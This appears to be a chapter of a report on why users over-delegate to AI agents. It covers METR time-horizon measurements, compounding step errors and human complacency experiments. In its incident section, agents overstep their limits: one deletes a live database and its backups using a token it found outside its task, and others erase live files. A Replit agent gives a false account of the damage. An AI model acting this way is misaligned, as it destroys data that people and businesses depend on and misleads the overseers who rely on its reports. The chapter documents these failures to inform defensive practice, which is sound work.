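An error about benefit can still lead to over-delegation. In the earlier example of a task that risks $1,000, raising C from $10 to $30 raised the required success rate from 83.3% to 90%. A user who believes C is $10 when it is $30 will use an agent that succeeds 85% of the time, and will end up $15 worse off on average than by doing the task by hand. The user also accepts a 3% chance of an uncaught failure.

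Experience doesn't necessarily correct the mistake. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 people on tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved them 7.5 seconds. They predicted their own unaided speed quite accurately but underestimated how long they would take with AI, and much of that time was spent writing prompts. On the easier tasks, people took ten seconds longer with AI than without it.

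In the last of these studies, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with or without AI, then let them choose whether to use it for later tasks. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started without it, and were more convinced that it saved time. The tasks were small ones done in a chatbot, so the results provide little evidence about how much time people save by giving an agent a day's work.

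For software development, the finding that AI slows developers down is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI cut working time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the newcomers, but both confidence intervals include no effect (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%). METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% held back some tasks to avoid doing them by hand. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and struggled to say how long each task had taken. METR is changing the design as a result.

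Later evidence suggests larger gains, though none of it comes from a randomised trial. Epoch AI examined the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated those times. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output if the code is as good and as concise as before, although others at METR disagree.

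Users' own estimates remain hard to interpret. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Respondents retrospectively put the increase in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. However, the trial had different participants and measured speed, not value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains.

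## METR's time horizons and success over many steps

An agent has to get many steps right to complete a task that takes an afternoon, so a user who judges it by how well it does one step will expect too much. End-to-end reliability is the chance that the agent completes the whole task correctly. METR, which also ran the productivity trials, measures how this chance falls as tasks get longer.

### How METR measures a time horizon

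METR begins by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish self-contained tasks as quickly as they can. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

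S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person and S(t) is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which on this curve equals h divided by 4^(1/β). If β is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

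A horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it, which is usually several times shorter. Horizons also don't add up across separate jobs. METR regards 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people or agents could divide the problems among themselves.

### The latest figures

Horizons grew quickly in 2026. In January, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest, at five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, was released two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about 12 hours, Cotra reports. According to Faisal, horizons were still doubling roughly every 3.6 months in November, when GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of one working week.

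The figures are less precise than they sound. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of METR's tasks and few were long enough to show its limits. METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more that January, but only from 14 to 31, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November tasks include longer ones, but METR mostly estimated how long they would take people, so "a working week" is a rough figure.

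In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a five-hour horizon could actually be about two hours or more than eleven. Taking people's failed attempts into account would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. METR expects an error in the opposite direction, with horizons that are too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. It compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer.

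Small samples were a problem before 2026 too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. Doubling a task's length also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that two-minute tasks and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Progress from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours.

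The kind of task probably matters more to users than any of these errors. METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other work, including self-driving and operating a computer. METR found that horizons grew similarly in other fields but differed in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The agents it tested also did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

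Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, agents managed tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam inferred these longer horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; METR did not measure them. The companies' staff may also have assigned some tasks that nobody could have completed, as Naam discusses, but these objections would have to explain a very large gap.

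A smaller test gives the same impression. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with chance q, and any error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the whole task succeeds with chance qⁿ.

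| Chance of success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of steps right is more likely than not to fail once a task reaches 69 steps. An agent that gets 99.9% right doesn't reach that point until 693 steps. A user who watches 20 steps could hardly tell the two apart, because they will see no errors 82% of the time with the first agent and 98% of the time with the second. Over 100 steps, however, the first will usually fail and the second will usually succeed.

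### Ord's half-life model

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied similar arithmetic to METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a person. Its chance of success then halves with each additional 50% horizon of task length:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. If the 50% horizon is h, the longest task the agent would complete with probability p is h × log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon (0.32h), and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth (0.0145h).

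Ord called the evidence "merely suggestive" and did not say the risk was exactly constant. He meant the model as a simple baseline that researchers could test against data. It overestimated the 80% horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR measured a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, while Ord's model predicts 44 minutes for the latter.

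METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Anyone who needs an agent to be that reliable has to estimate the horizon by extrapolating.

### How long a task can a user leave unchecked?

If an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly that of GPT-6 Astra, the length of task it can handle depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. The table compares Ord's model with METR's curve, assuming the curve is as steep as GPT-5's.

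| Required chance of success | Longest task, Ord's model | Longest task, METR's curve with GPT-5's steepness |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 12.9 hours | 7.3 hours |
| 90% | 6.1 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 95.5% | 2.7 hours | 57 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 9 minutes |

The 95.5% row shows the success rate that, as explained earlier, an unchecked task needs if it risks $1,000. A user who had heard that the agent could do a week's work could therefore leave it alone only with a task that would take a person an hour or, at best, two or three. If the task resembles real work inside OpenAI, where the 80% horizon was 16 minutes, the limit under Ord's model is little more than three minutes. These are all human working times, so a user can't use them to decide how long to let the agent run.

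The shape of the curve at high success rates is also uncertain. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Moss that allows equally long tasks to differ in difficulty, which changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. The table is best used to see how quickly the permissible task length shrinks, and users should test an agent on their own kind of task before relying on any particular row.

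### Repaired errors and linked errors

Agents run tests, read error messages and correct many of their own mistakes, whereas the calculation for independent steps treats every error as fatal. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine errors in ten. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an uncorrected error, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If the agent repaired only six in ten, the chance would be 67%. Better self-correction can therefore let an agent complete much longer tasks even if it makes just as many mistakes. It helps most with errors that cause a visible failure, such as code that crashes, and much less with wrong figures that look plausible.

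Errors also tend to cluster in the same runs. If an agent makes no errors in half its runs, because it has understood the task, and errs on 2% of steps in the other half, its average success rate per step is 99%. It would complete 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if its errors were independent. Clustering can therefore make an agent more reliable over a whole task than its average success rate per step would imply.

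They can also make it less reliable, if one error leads to more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, and at every turn the models had to look up some words and add their numbers to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure came from carrying out the steps. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but the accuracy of even the best model in the main experiment fell below 50% within 15 turns.

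Part of the decline came from the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers put more errors into the conversation history, later answers got worse, and larger models did not solve this. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. Leading agents now generally reason this way, so the decline is probably smaller today. The task was also artificial, with no test or error message to alert a model to a wrong total.

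In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) studied tasks closer to office work. They asked 19 models to make long series of edits to documents from 52 fields, including computer code, crystallography and music notation. Each edit had a matching instruction to undo it, so a perfect model would have ended with the original document. After 20 edits, even the leading models of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had corrupted 25% of the content on average. Giving models tools did not improve the results, and larger documents were corrupted more.

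The damage averaged about 1.4% of the remaining content per edit, but it came from occasional severe errors, so a user who inspected the first few edits could easily have found nothing wrong. The experiment alternated between making a change and undoing it, which few people do, and some of the damage may have come from the undoing. Newer models may also do better. But the experiment shows that models can damage parts of a document nobody asked them to change, and an editor who reads only the requested changes would miss this.

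### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Ord has since abandoned the constant failure rate, concluding in 2026, as Zhao recounts, that agents' risk of failure systematically declines during a task. Ord relied on work by Hamilton, who fitted a curve with a shape parameter that equals 1 when risk is constant and is lower when risk falls. Hamilton estimated 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. A user might take this to mean that an agent needs less watching once it has been working for a while.

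Zhao shows that METR's curve can't support that conclusion. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half have a constant 5% risk. In the first hour, 27.5% of runs fail, mostly on the risky tasks. The remaining runs are mostly on the safer tasks, so only 20.5% of them fail in the second hour. The overall risk appears to fall although no task has become safer.

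The lower figure still applies to a user who has checked the first hour's work and found it correct, because the task is probably one of the safe ones. A user who hasn't checked doesn't know whether the run has already gone wrong, and can't lower their estimate just because the agent is still working.

Zhao uses repeated runs to examine how the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant within each task, two runs of the same task should both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. Likewise, the 50% horizon for four successes out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose figures Zhao cites, found that it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, rather than four times. In Zhao's model, this implies that the risk rises during a task.

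Zhao's estimates for five leading models in METR's original data also count against a falling risk. In METR's newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. A simpler explanation for why runs agree so often is that human time may be a poor guide to difficulty, so an agent fails some tasks every time and never fails others. Runs launched together may also share a technical fault, which would make them agree more than they should. Zhao says researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths to settle the matter.

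### Consistency over repeated runs

A 50% success rate can mean that an agent completes every task half the time, or that it always completes half of the tasks and always fails the other half. METR found that GPT-5 was in between. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian's figures in Zhao's paper, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs across METR's data, compared with about 60% if runs had been independent.

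This affects how much a user can gain by trying again. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the mixed third, a second attempt raises its chance of solving a randomly chosen task at least once from 50% to 58%. If attempts were independent, the chance would rise to 75%. Repeating a failed task is therefore often a waste of time. A user can reasonably be encouraged by a success, because GPT-5 would then succeed again on the same task about five times in six. That applies only if the task really is the same, and a weekly report with new data may not be.

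For a recurring job, the relevant measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *τ-bench*, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt but fewer than 25% on all eight attempts. If it had been equally likely to complete every task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts only 2% of the time. Its failures were therefore concentrated on certain tasks, but a shop that relied on the 61% figure would still have treated many identical requests differently from one day to the next. GPT-4o is long out of date, but the distinction between single and repeated success applies to any agent.

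### Why people may expect too much of long tasks

Psychologists knew long before AI agents that people overestimate the chance that several likely events will all happen. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) let people choose between bets on drawing marbles. One bet paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most people preferred the second bet, even though it wins only 48% of the time.

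They underestimated the chance that at least one of several unlikely events would happen. Most preferred the even bet to one with a 52% chance of winning, which paid out if they drew at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red.

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, attributed both errors to anchoring, in which people start from the chance of a single event and adjust it too little for the number of events. Tversky and Kahneman argued that this makes people too optimistic about plans, which need every step to work, and makes them underestimate the risk of failure in complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail if any one of many parts does. A long agent task resembles both. Someone who anchors on an agent's 99% success rate per step might guess that it will complete 80% of 100-step tasks. If the agent doesn't repair its errors, the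 true figure is 37%.

Bar-Hillel's participants gave up very little by choosing a 48% chance over a 50% one, so the experiment shows the direction of the error better than its size. They also knew the odds and the number of draws, whereas someone using an agent rarely knows how many steps a task will take or how likely each one is to fail.

No published experiment appears to test this bias directly with users of AI agents. One could show people an agent's record on single steps, tell them how many steps a task has, and ask them to bet on whether the agent will complete the whole task. It would also help to include a group who see only the agent's finished work on short tasks, since many users may never think about steps and may assume that an agent which handles ten-minute jobs well can handle a day's work. Telling those users the error rate per step would do little good, but showing them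 the agent's record on day-long tasks might help.

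## The PocketOS database deletion and agents with too much access

A user who correctly judges an agent's chance of success can still over-delegate by giving it more access than they realise. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small software company, found that its coding agent could reach the live database its customers used to run their businesses.

### What happened

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its data with the hosting company Railway. On Friday 24 April, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was working for PocketOS. The next day, the company's founder, Jer Crane, published a timeline on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

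The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes before customers see them. When it came across a credential that did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway. It found the token it needed in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The volume held the live database, and the agent deleted it in nine seconds with a single command to Railway.

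Later accounts differ on which credential the agent used and how it deleted the data. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key to Amazon's cloud service, deleted the database, then found and deleted the backups. Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token and a single command. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the token was on the customer's own machine and gave access to everything in the customer's account. The token was therefore PocketOS's own, and the agent did not have to break into anything to use it.

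The backups disappeared along with the database, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he wrote, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

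On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that the recovery took 30 minutes once Crane was in touch with Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of fire or hardware failure, and Crane had evidently not known about them. The accident disrupted PocketOS and its customers for a weekend, but they apparently lost no data.

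### Four separate failures

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When Crane asked it to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. A language model can write a plausible explanation of a mistake whether or not it is true, so the command itself is better evidence than what Crane calls the agent's confession. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains why the volume the agent took for a staging volume held live data.

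The agent had instructions that should have made it more careful. It quoted one that prohibited destructive commands in Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting storage at a hosting company is not a Git command, so the agent could follow this rule and still delete the database. The people who write such rules have to foresee each dangerous action, and a model may ignore even a rule that clearly applies. Crane concluded that written instructions cannot be the only safeguard, and that the systems that carry out commands have to enforce limits themselves.

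The credential also gave far more access than its purpose required. Crane says that every Railway token gives unlimited access. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project, but concedes that Railway's website did not make the choice clear and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access. Crane needed a token that could only change domains, but Railway's ordinary tokens, as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where they can be used and not which operations they allow. Even a token restricted to PocketOS's live environment could presumably have deleted the live volume.

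The same command also cut off access to the backups. Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation that he found only afterwards: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". According to Railway's *Backups*, customers could schedule daily, weekly and monthly backups and keep the oldest for 89 days. Even a customer using all three schedules would have lost access to every copy at once. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, but the effect was much the same for a company trying to serve customers on Saturday morning.

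Finally, Railway did not delay the command or ask anyone to confirm it. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but Railway deleted the volume immediately if a program sent the same instruction through its API, the interface that software uses to issue commands. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that deletions through the API now have the same 48-hour delay.

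If four independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, all four will fail together only once in 10,000. PocketOS's safeguards were not independent, because a single token gave the agent control of both the data and the backups and let it bypass the delay on the website. George Gerchow, a security expert quoted in IANS's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), considers this the most frightening part of the story.

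### Who was responsible?

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that can stop an agent from damaging live systems, but Crane pointed to a case in December 2025 in which a Cursor agent kept running commands after its user had told it to run nothing. He considered Railway's failures worse because they put every Railway customer with live data at risk. He put off the question of whether Anthropic's model was also at fault. He wrote that his own company would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

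Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used the customer's fully privileged token to call an old part of Railway's API that lacked the delay. Tom's Hardware read Abdelwahab's longer post as an admission of some culpability. ABC News also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article includes no reply from either.

Other users blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," he replied, according to the Australian Computer Society (ACS). On Railway's forum, a user named sungkhum asked whether the company would fix the problems Crane had described (*Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*). Someone replied that people should be fine as long as they don't leave the key to a live system in a random file.

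Crane's reply fairly describes what he intended but is a poor defence. An agent that can read a developer's files and run commands can use every credential in those files, so the user has in effect given it all of them. PocketOS could also have kept a recent copy of its data outside Railway.

Still, Railway could have prevented the crisis most easily. It already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, and it extended the delay to the API within four days of the accident. Cursor and Anthropic are in the best position to make agents ask before using a credential from outside their task, because they can learn from accidents across all their customers, while each customer sees only its own. The rental firms suffered much of the harm, although they had not delegated anything to an agent.

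### Similar accidents

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from users' descriptions, wiped a live database and gave its user a false account of the damage. In remarks published by Fortune (2025), the user said he had relied on this account and would now challenge it.

A year later, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that the agent ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. To make the comparison, the command erases and rebuilds a "shadow" database, but the agent gave it the address of the live one. This reset all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews. Two tables disappeared because the command rebuilt the database from outdated instructions that omitted them.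 The agent reported the damage itself, and the developer could restore most of the information from backups and other sources.

In September 2026 a developer told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies of files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy in which 614 folders were pointers to the live files, InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports. While clearing out the old copy, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 live files, along with about 7,300 files it was supposed to delete. It also destroyed the Git history the developer needed to restore the live files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* says the deletion took 103 seconds and notes that the story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

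The ten successful tasks were weak evidence that the eleventh would be safe, especially if it carried a risk that the others did not.

Not every reported accident of this kind involves an agent. The broadcaster TV4 investigated the loss of the finished second series of its Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige* and found that a person had deleted it by mistake, with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). In October 2026, a few weeks before the premiere, the newspaper *Aftonbladet* had reported that an agent deleted the series. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated its sources' claim that the agent had access to the production server. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the show had to be edited again and will not appear until 2027.

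| Accident | Access the user knowingly gave | What the user apparently did not know |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Work in the staging environment | The agent could find a token that could delete live data and backups |
| Replit, July 2025 | Building an application, including its database | The agent's account of the damage was false |
| Personal website, July 2026 | Full control of the live database | The agent would use that database as scratch space |
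| 48,218 files, September 2026 | Changing copies of files, but not the originals | Folders in the test copy led to the originals |
| Television series, October 2026 | None, according to TV4 | The backup did not work |

Only the website's developer deliberately gave an agent full control of live data. At PocketOS and in the September accident, users thought they had confined the agent to a test environment, but they had overlooked a way out of it.

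The agents also made similar mistakes at PocketOS, on the personal website and in the September accident, each time treating live data as a disposable copy. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes another agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup. Better models may make this mistake less often, but they cannot always avoid it if they cannot see the difference between a live system and a test system from where they are working. A user can remove the ambiguity by giving the agent no access to the live system.

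### Incident reports do not give a rate

These stories show how agents destroy data, but not how often. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the PocketOS accident as incident 1469, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also records it. Neither source counts the times an agent worked without deleting anything, so nobody can calculate a rate from them. Most of the agents in these accidents ran Claude models, but that may only be because many developers use Claude.

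Reports can also be wrong or out of date. The OECD's AI-generated entry is dated 27 April and lists "significant data loss", although Crane had announced the recovery the day before. Dramatic accidents spread quickly, and Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. But companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their own mistakes, so the true number of accidents could be much higher than the number of reports, even if some reports are false.

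AppViewX, which sells tools for managing credentials, says that companies have 144 machine identities, such as the accounts programs use, for every human one, up from 92 two years earlier. Rubrik, a security vendor, surveyed more than 1,600 IT and security leaders and reports that 86% expected AI agents to outpace their organisation's safeguards within a year. Both companies profit from concern about agents, and neither figure measures how often agents cause damage. Usage records are a better starting point because they show what share of agents' actions are irreversible.

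### Limiting what an agent can reach

Security engineers have a long-standing rule called least privilege, which is to give a person or program only the access its task requires. For an agent, the relevant access is everything it can find, so users have to think about what is lying around on the machine as well as what they hand over. They can apply the rule in several ways:

- Give the agent its own account on the computer, or a separate machine, so that it cannot open the files where people keep their credentials. PocketOS's agent would then not have found the token.
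- Let the agent read live data but not change it. The agent on the personal website could have examined the live database and proposed corrections without being able to erase anything.
- Use credentials that expire after an hour or a day and allow only the operations the task needs. A forgotten token is harmless once it has expired.
- Have the agent make and test changes on a copy with its own password and no links to the original. The September accident shows why users should check this. They can delete an unimportant file from the copy and see whether the original is still there.
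- Keep backups in a different account, with a credential that the agent cannot reach, and try restoring them from time to time. Otherwise the first test of a backup may be the day it fails, as TV4's did.

An agent with read-only access can't delete data, but it can still leak it. Smith retells a case from Archit Lohokare, chief executive of AppViewX, in which someone told an agent to create a sample database for testing. The agent found a key, logged into a remote server and copied real customer data, including personal information, into a database that the whole team could see. A test database should therefore contain invented data, or real data with the personal details removed.

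When a task requires a change to a live system, the agent can prepare the change on a copy, and a person or a separate program can then apply it with a credential that the agent never sees. This takes longer, but it gives someone a chance to catch a mistake before it does damage. Nobody has that chance during a nine-second deletion, so the share of failures caught in time is close to zero in the rule for deciding.

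Customers who give agents a safer connection also have to find and cancel their old tokens, because an agent can still use them. Railway offers AI tools a connection that uses short-lived tokens and lets customers choose which projects an agent can touch. Abdelwahab writes that the connection's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". That may be true of an agent that uses only this connection, but PocketOS's agent called the API directly with a token it had found on disk.

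### Why users still give agents broad access

Narrow access takes time to set up and stops agents in the middle of their work. Lohokare says people who build agents tend to grant broad access at the start so that the agent does not stall later for lack of a permission. He sells a remedy for this, but Railway's experience supports him, since the easiest token for its customers to get was also the most powerful. According to Crane, customers had been asking for more limited tokens for years.

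Developers also bring habits from before they had agents. A token with unrestricted access in a forgotten file was always a risk if a thief got hold of it, but the developer's own tools did not search for it. Abdelwahab argues that people know why they are running a command and understand that live and test systems are different, whereas agents often do not. TV4's findings suggest this slightly overstates people's understanding, but a person who runs into a mismatched credential in a test system will rarely search unrelated files for a way to delete storage.

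The cost of restricting an agent's access also comes before the benefit. Suppose it takes $200 worth of work to restrict access properly, and that without the restrictions one task in 10,000 ends in a $50,000 accident. The restrictions then save $5 per task on average, so they pay for themselves after 40 tasks and save $5,000 over 1,000 tasks. But a user who skips them has a 90% chance of completing all 1,000 tasks without an accident, and will probably conclude that they would have been a waste of time.

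The restrictions save less if they interfere with the work. If they stall one task in 50, and each stall costs $50 to sort out, the net saving falls to $4 per task. If they stall one task in ten, the saving disappears. The saving also depends on the accident rate, which is invented in this example. At one accident per million tasks, the restrictions would need 4,000 tasks to pay for themselves even if they never stalled the agent. Incident reports don't give a real accident rate, so users can't be sure which case applies to them.

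A separate backup avoids most of this problem because the agent never needs access to it, so keeping one doesn't stall any tasks. It also protects against human error and failures at the host. Crane told ABC News that he was still "extremely bullish" on AI and would use it every day, but he had thought his company was protected. A copy of the database stored outside Railway the previous night would have limited PocketOS's loss to less than a day of bookings.

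## Flight-simulator experiments on complacency

A user who has limited what an agent can damage still has to notice when its work goes wrong. Decades before AI agents existed, psychologists used simulated cockpits to measure something very similar to d, the share of failures the user catches. In their best-known experiments, from 1993, people who had other work to do missed many failures of an automatic system, while people who only had to monitor it detected them very well.

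### Radar observers and control rooms

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers watched for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more submarines they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his "Clock Test", people watched a pointer move around a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step.

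According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Research Council, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Researchers call this fall the vigilance decrement. Later studies with many other tasks found that it is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. In many experiments people become less willing to report a signal, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are. Their ability to see signals doesn't necessarily decline. People who practise with frequent signals detect more of them later, even when signals have become rare.

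*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) applied this research to process plants and flight decks. Engineers automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine's work. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the operator can't keep up with the computer's decisions, and may not be able to judge them if human judgement was inadequate for the job. Operators who rarely control the process by hand also lose the skills they need in an emergency, so the most reliable systems may need the most operator training. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't guarantee that they pay attention, because they can copy down numbers without taking them in.

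### The 1993 experiments

Bainbridge's paper was mainly an argument. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested part of it in two experiments with 40 people, using a flight simulation on a personal computer (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 participants aged 19 to 43.

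Participants had three tasks on one screen:

- They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window.
- They operated pumps to keep the fuel in two main tanks at a set level.
- They monitored four temperature and pressure gauges, with help from an automatic system.

Sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one of the gauges malfunctioned and its pointer moved away from the centre. Usually the automatic system detected this, turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the moved pointer and press the right key.

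After participants had practiced all three tasks by hand, the researchers told them to focus on the target and the fuel because the gauges were now automated. The researchers also warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, and for others it alternated every ten minutes.

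| Automation | Malfunctions it caught in ten minutes | Failures left to the participant | Share of failures participants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 of 16 (87.5%) | 2 | Stayed low |
| Constant, low | 9 of 16 (56.25%) | 7 | Stayed low |
| Variable | 14 and 9 in turn | 2 and 7 in turn | Over 80% after the first 40 minutes |

The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the variable group caught significantly more failures in every later ten-minute period. For the last 20 of the 120 minutes, the researchers switched the automation off, which left all 16 malfunctions in each period to the participants. The constant group then improved but still did not catch up with the variable group.

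The two groups had monitored the gauges equally well during manual practice, and they responded equally quickly to the failures they noticed. They also did about equally well at the other two tasks, so the variable group's advantage did not appear to come from neglecting those tasks.

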